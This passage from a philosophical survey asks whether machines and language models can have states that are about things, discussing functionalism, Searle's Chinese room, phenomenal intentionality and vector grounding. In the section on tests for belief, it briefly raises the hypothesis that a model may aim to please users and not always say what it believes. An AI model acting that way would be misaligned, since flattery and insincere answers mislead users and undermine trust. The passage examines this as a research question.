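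The functionalist uses cases like this to deny the first premise of the argument from absent objects, that a physical state can be about a thing only because of physical relations to that thing. The code 101 has no relation to an actual arrangement with doors 1 and 3 open, because that arrangement never occurs. It does have relations to three real doors, to sensors and motors, and to the rest of the program, and the functionalist holds that these are enough to make it about the arrangement. Without the first premise, the argument doesn't show that physical states can't be about absent things, even if the functionalist accepts the other premises.

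A critic may rightly say that the doors exist and only their arrangement is missing, which makes this an easy case, closer to Ava's thought about Tuesday's weather than to a thought about a unicorn. But if the caretaker closes door 1 at six every evening, a more flexible robot could store a code at noon for how the doors will be at six. If it could also combine a state for doors with one for the north wall, it could plan for a door that nobody has built.

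A much simpler robot could behave exactly the same way. It would have a table with eight rows, one for each arrangement its sensors might report, with the door to open listed in each row. When the doors were at 100, it would look up that row and open door 2, without using any code for 101. Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, makes a similar point with an impossibly large machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type in an hour's conversation. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a jukebox. For functionalism, then, behaviour is not all that matters. To find out whether a system represents alternatives, one has to look inside it or change its circumstances. If the hinges of door 3 were oiled and the planner were given the new time, it would act differently, but the table would stay the same.

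### From tracking to wanting and fearing

The robot is still far from being a creature with beliefs and fears. Morton's *From Tracking Relations to Propositional Attitudes* describes how a system might get part of the way there, starting with one animal tracking another. Suppose an antelope could be in any of three places. A lion that is tracking it will find it at the first place if it is there, and likewise for the second and the third. The antelope is in only one of them, but all three conditionals are true because the lion has an ability that would have worked in each case. So even this ordinary relation to a real antelope involves places where the antelope is not.

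Morton next mentions the place as well as the animal. "The lion locates the antelope at the waterhole" is very close to "the lion knows that the antelope is at the waterhole". He then allows for mistakes. If a pane of glass bends the light, a person may point a few degrees to one side of an object in front of her, and we would naturally explain this by saying she thinks the object is there.

He treats fear and desire as ways of keeping track of what to do. Toby is afraid that a small spider will jump on his head, so he puts on his hat and holds it down. The spider is harmless, but Toby attends to acts that would protect him if it jumped. Zsofia wants to eat an apple, so she notices ways of getting it into her mouth. Like the robot, both respond to what would happen in situations that may never arise.

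These cases still involve a real spider and a real apple. Zsofia might instead want the apple of eternal youth, which she can't keep track of because it doesn't exist. Morton suggests that grammar extends these descriptions to things people can't track. Once people can say "Zsofia thinks that the apple is on the branch", they can put any sentence after "that", including "there is life on Mars". But this concerns how people describe one another, and it doesn't show what in Zsofia makes the description true. Morton wants to show how talk of beliefs could grow out of talk of tracking, without claiming to define belief or to know how many beliefs have such a basis. His account makes it easier to see the robot's codes as early relatives of beliefs, but thoughts about the apple of eternal youth still seem to need combination.

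### Whether the codes are really about doors

Combination explains thoughts of winged horses only if something already makes one state about horses and another about wings. A functionalist can borrow an explanation of this from theories of information or selected function, but must then deal with their difficulties. Block accepts that some such addition is needed. His version of Swampman is only a brain, with no connection to eyes or ears. It might go through the same process as a brain thinking that Bernini vandalized the Pantheon, but nothing has ever connected it to Bernini or the Pantheon. Block concludes that a system's intelligence depends on what it can do, but that its intentionality depends partly on its past.

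It is doubtful that each state could get its content solely from its place among the others. Rapaport argues in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* that a symbol's role in a complete system of symbols gives all the meaning that a program needs to understand language. But the robot's program could also control three water valves, with times for opening them and for filling a tank by different pipes. Nothing in the codes would make 101 about doors instead of valves. A richer system would exclude more alternatives, since few things behave like doors in every way that people know about, but it might not exclude all of them.

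Schweizer presses this objection in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*. A computer's operations depend only on the form of its symbols, and he argues that any formal system has many possible interpretations. Even a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers fits other structures that mathematicians never intended it to describe. If those axioms don't determine what they are about, he thinks a program that processes Chinese is unlikely to determine what its symbols mean.

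The obvious reply is that this robot's sensors point at doors and its motors turn door handles. Schweizer thinks this only moves the problem, because someone could replace a door with an identical one, or feed the sensors simulated signals, without changing the robot's internal states. But this shows only that nobody could work out a signal's source from the signal alone. A footprint may not show which of two identical twins made it, yet one of them did. If content depends partly on where signals actually come from, the robot's internal states don't have to determine by themselves what they are about.

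Schweizer resists this because he thinks a science of the mind should explain behaviour by what is inside the organism. He adds that content has no effect on what a computer does. The code 101 affects the robot through its physical form, and would affect it in the same way if it were about nothing. He is right about how the code affects the motors. But a complete list of voltages would not explain why the parcel reached the storeroom, because that explanation has to mention that the codes matched the doors.

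His conclusion doesn't favour people over machines. Like Tallis, he thinks that physical causes run the wrong way for aboutness, which would need something like an arrow from the mind to its object, so he denies that even human states have original intentionality. If a robot could do everything a person can do without this property, he takes that as a reason to think that people lack it too. He is willing to call inner structures "representations" if this helps to predict behaviour. A functionalist can agree that there is no arrow but deny that aboutness requires one.

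Another complaint is that the codes are about doors only because a programmer decided so, which would make their content derived. A programmer did choose the codes, but the fact that a system has a designer doesn't by itself show that all its content is derived. Block describes original content as the content that a system's representations have *for that system*, and says that nobody can change it at will. People could agree tomorrow to use the word "door" for valves, but if the engineers relabelled the codes as valve settings, the robot would still turn door handles. A training procedure could also produce the codes without anyone deciding which pattern went with which door, by starting with random connections and keeping the ones that got parcels delivered. Someone would still have chosen the task, and Searle would say that the content was still only in the eye of the observer.

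### Robby's translators

Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, argues that a functional theory can't rest on a single example and must give the right content, in physical terms, to every state that has content. It must also exclude the wrong candidates, which he thinks is harder.

In his story, a robot called Robby mines a medicinal chemical, C1, on a distant planet. When the market for C1 collapses, his owner moves him to another planet, where conditions distort his sensors. He now reports four kilograms of C1 less than a metre down whenever there are forty pounds of C2, an industrial solvent, between 50 and 75 feet down. The owner fits a $3 translator between Robby's language centre and his voice, which turns these reports into true statements about C2. A second translator, behind his microphones, turns "C2" back into "C1"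 so that his own speech doesn't confuse him.

If the translators are part of Robby, his states seem to be about C2. If they are separate devices, his states seem to be about C1, and the translators mistranslate them. Anderson thinks a functional theory can only draw this line arbitrarily. He then imagines the same being done to a neighbour, Sally. A kidnapper takes her to a planet and hides two translators in her brain. It seems to her that she is growing flowers, but she is really mining C2 for him. It would be absurd, and an insult to her, to say that she now wants to mine C2. Anderson thinks her moral status settles the matter, and he bases that status on her being conscious.

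The functionalist can reject the conclusion about Sally without mentioning consciousness. Anderson relies on a remark by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim that behaviour fixes intentional states, but functional-role theories also count what happens inside the system. Sally's state leads her to expect petals and seeds, not solvent. Robby's central system still produces a sentence to the effect that he wants to provide the world with a medicine, which suggests C1. Anderson's objection about boundaries is harder to answer. Block's inner roles stop at the skin, and Robby has no obvious equivalent boundary between himself and a part someone bought for $3. In such cases there may be no definite answer about what a state means. That would be awkward for the theory, but it wouldn't follow that there is never an answer.

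Anderson's demand for the complete range is reasonable if the claim is that a machine could think anything a person can. A robot with eight codes for doors is no evidence of that, and nobody has worked out a functional theory in enough detail to cover regret, irony and the plot of a novel. But the argument from absent objects is supposed to show that *no* physical state could be about an absent thing, so one clear case is enough to refute it.

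### Whether two thinkers could share a thought

Suppose Ava would infer that an animal is dangerous from learning that it is a tiger, and her brother would not. If every inference affects content, they mean different things by "tiger" and can't even disagree about tigers. Since any two people differ in some belief, it seems that nobody would ever share a thought.

One reply is that only some inferences count, most naturally those that hold because of meaning alone, such as the inference from being a cat to being an animal. But many philosophers doubt that we can separate these from inferences that depend on facts about the world. Block also warns that if we leave out everything people have merely found out about cats and dogs, "cat" and "dog" may end up with the same role. He prefers to replace exact sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. On this view, the two astronomers had similar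 enough thoughts to be rivals, which seems sensible, though the view leaves open how to measure the similarity.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a related problem that matters more for absent objects. Someone may think that rattling snakes are dangerous without thinking that snakes in general, or things that rattle, are dangerous. The role of "rattling snake" then doesn't follow from the separate roles of "rattling" and "snake", but the explanation of winged horses assumed that the role of a whole does follow from the roles of its parts. Block replies that someone who holds that every inference counts can treat inferences from sentences about rattling snakes as part of the role of "snake". This restores the rule that the parts determine the whole, but only by putting facts about the whole into the parts, so it doesn't help with a combination that nobody has thought of before. Explaining a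 new combination seems to require that a core of each part's role stay the same from one combination to the next. A functionalist who relies on combination therefore has good reason to say that only some inferences count.

Mistakes are a problem for role theories, as they were for causal ones. Saul Kripke asked what distinguishes two people who both say that 57 + 65 is 5. One means addition by "+" and has made a mistake. The other is correct, because by "+" he means an operation that gives 5 for those two numbers but otherwise matches addition. If a role includes whatever a person actually does, the same role seems to fit both. How they correct themselves may distinguish them, unless their corrections could be the same too. Block calls the approach a framework and not yet a theory, partly because its defenders have not agreed on whether roles include people's mistakes.

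### Systems trained on text

A language model learns words from how people use them in sentences, so functional-role theories seem to suit it well. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that the best fit is the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism. On his view, the meaning of a sentence depends on the inferences that a community of speakers accepts as proper. Many of these are not valid in formal logic. "I have twenty dollars, so I can buy this twenty-dollar paperback" needs extra premises, such as that a shop sells it, but people accept it without them. Arai and Tsugawa point out that a language model learns such inferences from text, along with whatever formal logic it has, without anyone programming them in.

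The resemblance is real, but people's writing is also full of bad inferences, and a model can learn those too. A sentence that often comes after another can't always be properly inferred from it. Arai and Tsugawa look for a standard of proper inference partly in the later training, in which people rank a model's answers. These rankings do express a standard, but it may concern what people like as much as which inferences are proper.

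Arai and Tsugawa also use language models to answer Fodor and Lepore. A model learns "bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, and nothing marks the first as true by meaning and the second as a claim about cows. They think the criticism is much weaker if there is no sharp line between the two kinds of truth. But Fodor and Lepore also used the lack of a sharp line against role theories, because without one there is no obvious way to stop every inference from counting toward a word's meaning. The way models learn seems to make that problem worse.

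Brandom's theory allows perception to play a part in meaning. Arai and Tsugawa accept that a model trained only on text fits a more extreme version that leaves perception out, and that models which also process images may fit Brandom's version better. They also say their reading is neutral about whether the models have mental content. So even if they are right about the sentences a model produces, it doesn't follow that its activations are about anything. A functionalist would need experiments to find out whether an activation for a winged horse has the right effects on other activations. Even then, some functionalists might not be satisfied. Block himself was willing to settle for a theory that covered human intentionality but not everything else that might have intentionality.

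On Harman's version, a text-only model also lacks part of the role of a concept like red, because it has never seen anything red. This may not settle whether the model can have the concept. Fodor pointed out that Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age, could mean the same as other people by "Water tastes great". Block replied that a role theorist can explain this by saying that they were all thinking about the same stuff. Keller, however, could feel and drink water. If a model trained only on text has thoughts about water, it must be connected to water through the writing of people who have drunk it.

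## Views on which aboutness needs consciousness or a living brain

John Searle, an American philosopher, accepted that physical states can be about absent things but denied that a computer's states are about anything. He argued that computers manipulate symbols without attaching any meaning to them. Other philosophers hold that original intentionality comes from conscious experience, which would exclude any computer that isn't conscious.

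### The Chinese room

In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle attacks "strong AI", his name for the view that having a mind is just a matter of running the right program. He points out that on this view, even a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have thoughts if it ran the right program. John McCarthy, who invented the term "artificial intelligence", was similarly willing to attribute beliefs to a simple machine. When Searle asked him what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy said it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold and that the temperature was fine.

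Searle's argument against strong AI is short:

1. A program consists entirely of rules about the form, or syntax, of symbols.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about Kansas City is about Kansas City.
3. Syntax is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to give anything a mind.

Under a typical rule, the machine erases one symbol and prints another when it is in a certain state. It can follow this rule whatever the symbols stand for, even if they stand for nothing.

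To show that syntax is not enough, Searle tells a story, first published in 1980, in which he is locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. He knows no Chinese, but the rules identify the symbols by shape and tell him which ones to pass out when others come in. The people outside call what they pass in "questions" and what he passes out "answers", and his answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand them, and following the rules would never teach him to. If someone passes in an English question about his age, however, he understands it and means his reply. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules as a program wouldn't understand Chinese either, since it would have nothing that he lacks.

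The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the baskets, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the system, like him, has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings. In the 1980 version he also imagined memorizing the rule book and doing all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

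This answer is weaker than it looks. If Searle ran the program in his head, his brain might support two thinkers, and we would learn nothing about one by asking the other, who speaks English. Two thinkers in one brain may sound far-fetched, but so is running the program in one's head. Suppose the program is a language model with 100 billion weights, and that producing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Working at one step a second without sleep, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. Probably no one has reliable intuitions about what such a process would understand. Searle's own failure to understand Chinese is therefore poor evidence about whether the system does.

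Another reply is to put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle then imagines himself working in a room inside the robot's skull. When the robot picks up a hamburger, the symbol for hamburger comes into the room, but he doesn't know what caused it and so can't tell what it means. He concludes that causal connections with the world are irrelevant unless some mind represents them. Tracking theorists deny this. They hold that a state can be about hamburgers because of its connections with hamburgers, even if nobody knows about those connections. Ava could think about cows long before she knew that she had a retina. Searle may be right that such connections are not enough, but tracking theorists don't have to accept his story as a reason to think so.

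### The causal powers of the brain

Searle accepts that some machines can think, since he calls the brain a machine. He also accepts that an artificial molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would presumably think, and that Martians with only green slime in their heads could have minds. But he holds that brain processes cause minds, and that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as a diesel engine that drives a car as fast as a petrol engine must have at least the same power output. On this view, thinking is a biological process like digestion, and we should not expect a program to think any more than we would expect it to digest a meal.

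The trouble with the comparison is that engineers can measure an engine's power, but nobody has a way to measure the power to cause thoughts, so nobody can check whether a computer chip has it. Searle's conclusion is also about programs *by themselves*. A language model in use is a program running on chips, which have electrical states and connections with the rest of the world. If Searle is right, running a certain program doesn't guarantee that these chips have thoughts, but it doesn't follow that they have none.

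Searle also points out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and asks why anyone would expect a simulation of thinking to think. The warning is fair, but a computer that simulates somebody adding two numbers does produce their sum. Searle and the defenders of strong AI disagree about whether thinking is more like raining or more like adding.

### Strong, moderate and weak forms of the consciousness view

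The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes an argument Searle developed in the early 1990s that ties content to consciousness. People always think of a thing in a particular way. For example, someone can think of Venus as the evening star and not as the morning star. Searle argued that no physical or functional facts about an unconscious state could settle which way it represents something. He concluded that an unconscious state could have content only by being a disposition to produce conscious states. Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle's notion of a way of representing things already assumed consciousness, and that the argument fails without that assumption.

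Searle's argument belongs to a larger family of views known as phenomenal intentionality theory. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. According to the theory, some experiences are about things simply because of what they are like. Anyone who has an experience as of a red cube thereby represents a red cube, and needs no further connection with cubes. The theory comes in three strengths:

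- **Strong:** all intentional states get their content in this way.
- **Moderate:** all intentional states either get their content in this way or derive it at least partly from states that do.
- **Weak:** some intentional states get their content in this way.

Most defenders hold at least the moderate form. Few hold the strong form, because people don't seem to have enough experiences to account for everything they believe. The weak form allows for other states, in people or machines, whose content has nothing to do with consciousness.

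### Colours, tastes and rabbits

One argument for the theory is that tracking theories get the content of some experiences wrong. Mendelovici and Bourget collect examples in *Naturalizing intentionality: Tracking theories versus phenomenal intentionality theories*. Purple looks like a mixture of two colours and pure blue doesn't, but nothing in the way surfaces reflect light corresponds to this difference. If a taste were about the chemical it tracked, how similar two chemicals taste should match how similar they are chemically. But aspartame, an artificial sweetener, has close chemical relatives that taste very different from it, and a wide variety of compounds taste bitter.

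A tracking theorist can reply that an experience may represent a chemical in a misleading way, just as a map may show two very similar countries in clashing colours without misrepresenting either. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that if the way of representing accounts for everything we recognize as the content, the tracked chemical no longer explains anything. That seems reasonable for colours and tastes, but it has less force for a belief that the bus is late, where what the state tracks appears to match what the person believes quite well.

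Another argument is that a thought's causes don't settle what it is about. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and legs that are still joined together, so whatever causes a thought about one also causes a thought about the other. According to the argument, a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth couldn't tell which of the two people were thinking about. But people do seem to think about rabbits rather than rabbit parts. Defenders of the theory say that consciousness determines what the thought is about, because thinking about a rabbit is a different experience from thinking about a collection of rabbit parts.

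This requires conscious thoughts to have a character of their own, apart from any words or pictures that go with them. There is some evidence that they do. People who know French experience a French news broadcast differently from people who don't. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" also seems to feel different when a reader switches between its two meanings. Critics say that only the accompanying images, emotions or inner speech differ. One of them, Robert Wilson, tried thinking that George Bush was president, and noticed sights and sounds from a televised speech. After a short break, he thought the same thing again and noticed nothing of the kind.

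Even if thoughts have a distinctive feel, it may not be fine-grained enough to determine what they are about. Kripke describes an operation that gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but gives 5 for larger ones. If feel determined meaning, then meaning addition would have to feel different from meaning this operation, even to someone who had only ever added small numbers, where the two agree. It's hard to believe anyone could feel this difference.

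The argument also implies that physicalism is false. If physical facts don't determine content but consciousness does, then physical facts don't determine what people are conscious of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a physicalist will resist the argument for this reason. Adam Pautz, who defends a form of the theory, has related objections to the argument.

Experience and content might also go together because experience depends on content. Many philosophers hold that a conscious state is a state with content that meets further conditions, such as being usable by the rest of the mind in certain ways. On that view, a machine could have states about things before it was conscious, or without ever becoming conscious.

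### Absent objects and unconscious beliefs

Kriegel uses the consciousness view to complete his non-relational account of thinking. On that account, thinking of Vulcan was just a way that Le Verrier was, and Kriegel adds that it was a way of being conscious. Experiences are usually thought to be properties of the person who has them, so a conscious thought of Vulcan would not require Vulcan to exist. Pautz and Bourget prefer a relational version, on which an experience relates a person to abstract properties or propositions that exist whether or not Vulcan does.

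Like other non-relational views, Kriegel's version still has to explain how thoughts connect with the world. Walter Ott argues that intentionality must involve a relation to things outside the mind, and that most versions of the theory don't explain how consciousness could supply one. Some defenders appeal to resemblance, and others to causal relations, which are the starting point of tracking theories.

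Unconscious beliefs are a problem for the theory because people have so many of them. While Ava sleeps without dreaming, she still believes there is milk in the fridge, but there is nothing it is like for her to believe it. Galen Strawson accepts that "[t]o have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state." On his view, Ava is merely disposed to have a conscious thought about milk if someone asks.

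Searle agreed that an unconscious belief is a disposition to produce conscious thoughts, but he held that the disposition has content, which it gets from those thoughts. One objection is that people's conscious thoughts can conflict with what they believe. A man may sincerely think, whenever the question comes up, that women are as capable as men, yet behave in ways that show he believes otherwise. Others who think content depends on consciousness say that an unconscious belief gets its content from its functional relations to a range of conscious states.

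Kriegel appeals instead to an ideal interpreter, a perfectly rational being who knows all the facts about the world and everyone's experiences. An unconscious state has a certain content if this interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. Its content therefore derives from conscious states, which may be the interpreter's own.

### What follows for a machine

If a language model is not conscious, then on the strong form of the theory, nothing inside it is about anything. On the moderate form, its activations could have content only by deriving it from conscious states. If that requires a disposition to produce conscious states, the activations have no content, because they never produce any. If relations to conscious states are enough, the only conscious states available are those of the people who wrote the training text or who read the output, so the model's content would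 be much like that of writing on a page.

Kriegel's version is less restrictive because, as the encyclopedia states it, his condition doesn't require the state to belong to a conscious creature. An ideal interpreter might be as justified in assigning a certain content to an activation as in assigning one to Ava's belief while she sleeps. The activation's content would be derived, like the content of nearly everything Ava believes at any given moment.

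The encyclopedia also applies the strong and moderate forms only to intentional states that *actually* exist. Both forms allow that creatures could exist whose states are about things without any help from consciousness. A new kind of machine could therefore be a counterexample to the moderate form, even if that form had been true of every animal that ever lived. Ruling out such a machine requires the stronger claim that aboutness without consciousness is impossible.

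Under phenomenal intentionality theory, a conscious language model would have original intentionality only to the extent that its experiences are about something. The content of those experiences would depend on what they were like for the model, which might have little to do with the text it produces. A model could print a sentence about rain while experiencing something else. The theory also doesn't specify which physical things are conscious, so its defenders need a separate theory to decide whether any machine is.

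### Copying hieroglyphs

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that a conscious model might still have no meaning of its own. He imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but they have meaning only for someone who can read them. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness and a goal are not enough for meaning. In his view, meaning requires states that work as beliefs, which can be correct or incorrect *for the system itself* and which the system can recognize as mistaken.

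He thinks present language models lack such states because their training makes them good at producing probable text, whether or not it is true. He says a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent.

The copier shows that a conscious being can produce symbols it doesn't understand, so a conscious model wouldn't necessarily understand the sentences it printed. But she has other states with content. She can see that one sign looks like an owl, and she may wrongly believe that she has finished a line. So she isn't an example of a conscious being with no meaning of its own, and a defender of the consciousness view can accept everything in the story.

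The argument from a model trained on nonsense is less convincing. A child who heard only nonsense might learn to babble it fluently, but we couldn't conclude anything from that about children who learn a real language. Training a model to predict text may also produce states that can be right or wrong about the world, if such states improve its predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. Krzanowski allows that a complex enough system could have commitments of its own. He claims that present models have no mechanism for them, which researchers can partly test by looking inside the models.

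### Whether human intentionality is derived too

Searle distinguished three remarks about thirst. When he says he is thirsty, he reports a state that really is directed at drinking. When he says his lawn is thirsty, he means only that it is in a condition in which he would be thirsty. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" does mean that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. People who deny that computers have original intentionality usually compare a computer's states to the lawn or to the French sentence.

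Daniel Dennett denied that human thoughts are as different from these as Searle supposed. He imagined a vending machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts it into a certain state, and if a worthless metal disc does the same, the machine has made a mistake. If the machine is then moved to Panama to accept a local coin that has the same effect, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. What the state means depends on the job that people have given the machine. Dennett thought that the states of human brains also get their meaning from a job, one given to them by natural selection.

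Dennett has shown that the content of human thoughts has a source outside the thinker, in natural selection. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a machine's states can't have original intentionality because their content came from outside. But it doesn't follow that human thoughts have derived content in the sense that written words do. Written words have meaning only because people interpret them. Natural selection has no thoughts, so it can't give brain states content in that way, and on teleosemantic theories a brain state has its function whether or not anyone interprets it.

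Dennett also thought that if attributing beliefs and desires to a thing predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, then the thing has them, and there is no deeper fact about whether it *really* does. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Nobody could predict them as well by calculating what its circuits will do. He thought these attributions pick out real patterns, so they aren't mere fictions. Someone who followed every atom in Ava's body might predict her walk to the shop, but would miss the fact that she would have gone by bicycle if it had been faster.

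Block's imaginary machine, which looks up a stored reply to anything a person might type, is a problem for Dennett's view. We could predict its replies very well by treating it as a person who wants to answer sensibly, but it seems to have no thoughts. Dennett could answer that such a machine would be far too large to build, so good predictions are still a reliable guide to whether things that actually exist have thoughts. This answer defends his method in practice, but not his claim that there is no deeper fact.

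Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT has beliefs with an argument like Dennett's. They imagine a woman called Alex, who can think that quarks come in three colours because she learned words that already had meanings. Even her perceptual beliefs have their contents because evolution selected her senses to represent certain things. The contents of her beliefs therefore come from outside her, yet nobody doubts that she has beliefs. So a language model's states could be beliefs even though their contents came from human writing. Cappelen and Dever add that if Alex's beliefs count as original because she could decide to use a word in a new sense, a language model can do that too when asked.

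They are right that a belief can get its content from elsewhere. This removes an objection but leaves open whether language models have beliefs. Emma Borg, whom they quote, accepts that a model's sentences are meaningful, but she doubts that the model thinks or understands them, because it is neither an agent nor conscious. Her doubt doesn't depend on where the sentences get their meaning.

For positive evidence, Cappelen and Dever rely mainly on ordinary observation. Hundreds of millions of people have asked ChatGPT questions and found that it understood them, and they think this counts for far more than some philosophers' reactions to an odd story about a locked room. However, the people outside Searle's Chinese room would also say that it understood them, even if Searle was right that it understood nothing. Since people would make these judgements whether or not the system understood them,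 further judgements of this kind add little evidence.

### Tests for belief and desire

Goldstein and Levinstein instead ask whether language models meet the conditions set by existing theories of belief and desire. They set aside theories that base content on irreducible facts about consciousness, because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the right sort of consciousness. Their results will therefore not persuade someone who holds such a theory.

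The interpretationist test comes from philosophers such as Dennett. A system passes if its behaviour is complex enough that beliefs and desires are the best explanation of it. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after it had been the player who accepts or refuses. More recent models can work as agents that write software, dividing a task into steps, testing the results and changing the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes that the error is in a certain file.

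The main difficulty is that small changes in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to identify any goal that the model pursues throughout. An agent's goals also come from its user, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that each session begins without any memory of earlier ones. (This last limitation seems less important, since engineers can give an agent a store of notes.)

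Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to deal with the instability. Each session might involve a separate agent, one wanting to win at chess and another wanting to write a poem. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users because it doesn't always say what it believes. The second suggestion is risky because almost any behaviour could be an attempt to please somebody. It would be useful if it predicted something that a list of the model's habits did not.

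The representationalist test requires an internal state that represents something and has the causal role of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models have states that represent things, but they are less sure that these states guide behaviour steadily enough to be beliefs. They expect this test to be easier to settle because researchers can examine a model's activations far more completely than they can examine a living brain. They find the evidence on both tests suggestive but inconclusive.

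### Where the disagreement lies

Suppose that a future language model passes both tests but isn't conscious. Its states track things in the world and work as beliefs do, they came from a process much like selection, and attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour better than anything else could. Dennett would say that it has beliefs and that there is nothing further to ask. Searle would ask whether its chips have the same powers as a brain, and a defender of the moderate consciousness view would ask which conscious states its content came from. All three could accept the same description of the model's behaviour and inner workings, but they disagree about whether the facts in that description are enough for original intentionality.

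Experiments on the model could not settle this, because both sides expect the same results. Unconscious states in people are probably a better place to look. Suppose Ava drives home with her mind on something else and brakes at a red light without being conscious of it. A state in her brain registers the light, and it seems natural to say that this state is about the light. A defender of the moderate view can say that the state gets its content from its connections with her conscious experiences, such as those of other red lights. A tracking theorist or a functionalist will say that a state that detected red lights and caused braking would be about the light even in a creature that had never been conscious of anything.

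## Whether a language model's states are about the world or only about text

A dictionary written entirely in Chinese defines Chinese words using other Chinese words. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only this dictionary could follow definitions from word to word for years without learning that one of the words means rain. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to raise the symbol grounding problem. If a computer only connects symbols with other symbols, how could they be about anything, apart from what people take them to mean?

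Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about language models, which turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) and do arithmetic on them. A model that learns only from text receives no sensory input from rain, for example. Many current models also learn from images, but most of the arguments concern text-only models, which are the harder case.

In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two castaways on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. Bender and Koller conclude that because the octopus has no experience of coconuts, it can't know what "coconut" means, however sensible its replies. They expected it to fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho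 Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often answer such questions plausibly. But good answers don't show that anything in the octopus is about coconuts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière treat whether anything in it is about coconuts as a separate question from whether it understands what it sends.

Adding a camera would not by itself solve the problem, because it supplies more numbers, and we would still need to explain why those numbers are about coconuts and not just about patterns of light. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns from recordings of people's sensory signals and movements. It would have much more information about the world than a text model, but it would still be learning from traces left by other creatures.

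### Two conditions for being about the world

The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions from teleosemantics. A state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information.

Text can supply the information because the people who write it live in the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also thinks these indirect connections are much like the ones people often rely on. Goldstein and Levinstein add evidence from probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to a model's activations to see what the activations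 can predict.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) sees a difficulty, because people often write about what is absent, past, future or fictional. The word "coconut" in a message is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. This difficulty seems smaller for lasting facts. A million sentences about Warsaw leave little doubt about where it is, even though a single one doesn't show that Warsaw is nearby.

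Information is easy to find, as Tallis's puddle showed, so most of the argument depends on selection.

### Training as selection

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, so that some can leave more offspring than others. Pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token, has no such population because it changes a single network step by step. Williams avoids this difficulty by following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts learning from feedback, along with natural selection, among the processes that can stabilize a behavior. On this view, what matters is that a system behaves as it does now because that behavior had certain results before. Training fits this description, and the extension seems reasonable, since Papineau already allowed learning to count as a kind of selection. It is harder to say what training selects *for*.

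In pre-training, an output succeeds if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rest their main argument on preference training. People compare several answers to the same question, usually under instructions to favour honest and helpful ones. A separate network learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide further changes to the language model's weights. A state that carries information about where Warsaw is helps the model answer questions about Warsaw correctly. Correct answers get higher scores, so training preserves the state because it carries that information. The state can have the function of tracking the facts even if it often fails to do so, just as a vervet's eagle call is about eagles even if most such calls are false alarms.

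They argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. People can describe the same facts in many ways, so a model can save space by storing the facts instead of the descriptions. For example, a hundred towns form 4,950 pairs. If there are 20 ways to say which of two towns is further north, a model that memorized the sentences would have to store 99,000 of them. A model that stored the latitude of each town would need only 100 numbers, plus some rules for turning them into sentences.

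Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers found that its activations encoded which squares were empty, which held the current player's discs and which held the opponent's. When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, so the network was using this record. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that games are a special case, because their rules are fixed and ordinary text is much messier. The example also may not get beyond text at all. A list of moves completely determines the position on the board, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a complicated property of the list, even if a random generator produced the moves and nobody ever set out a board.

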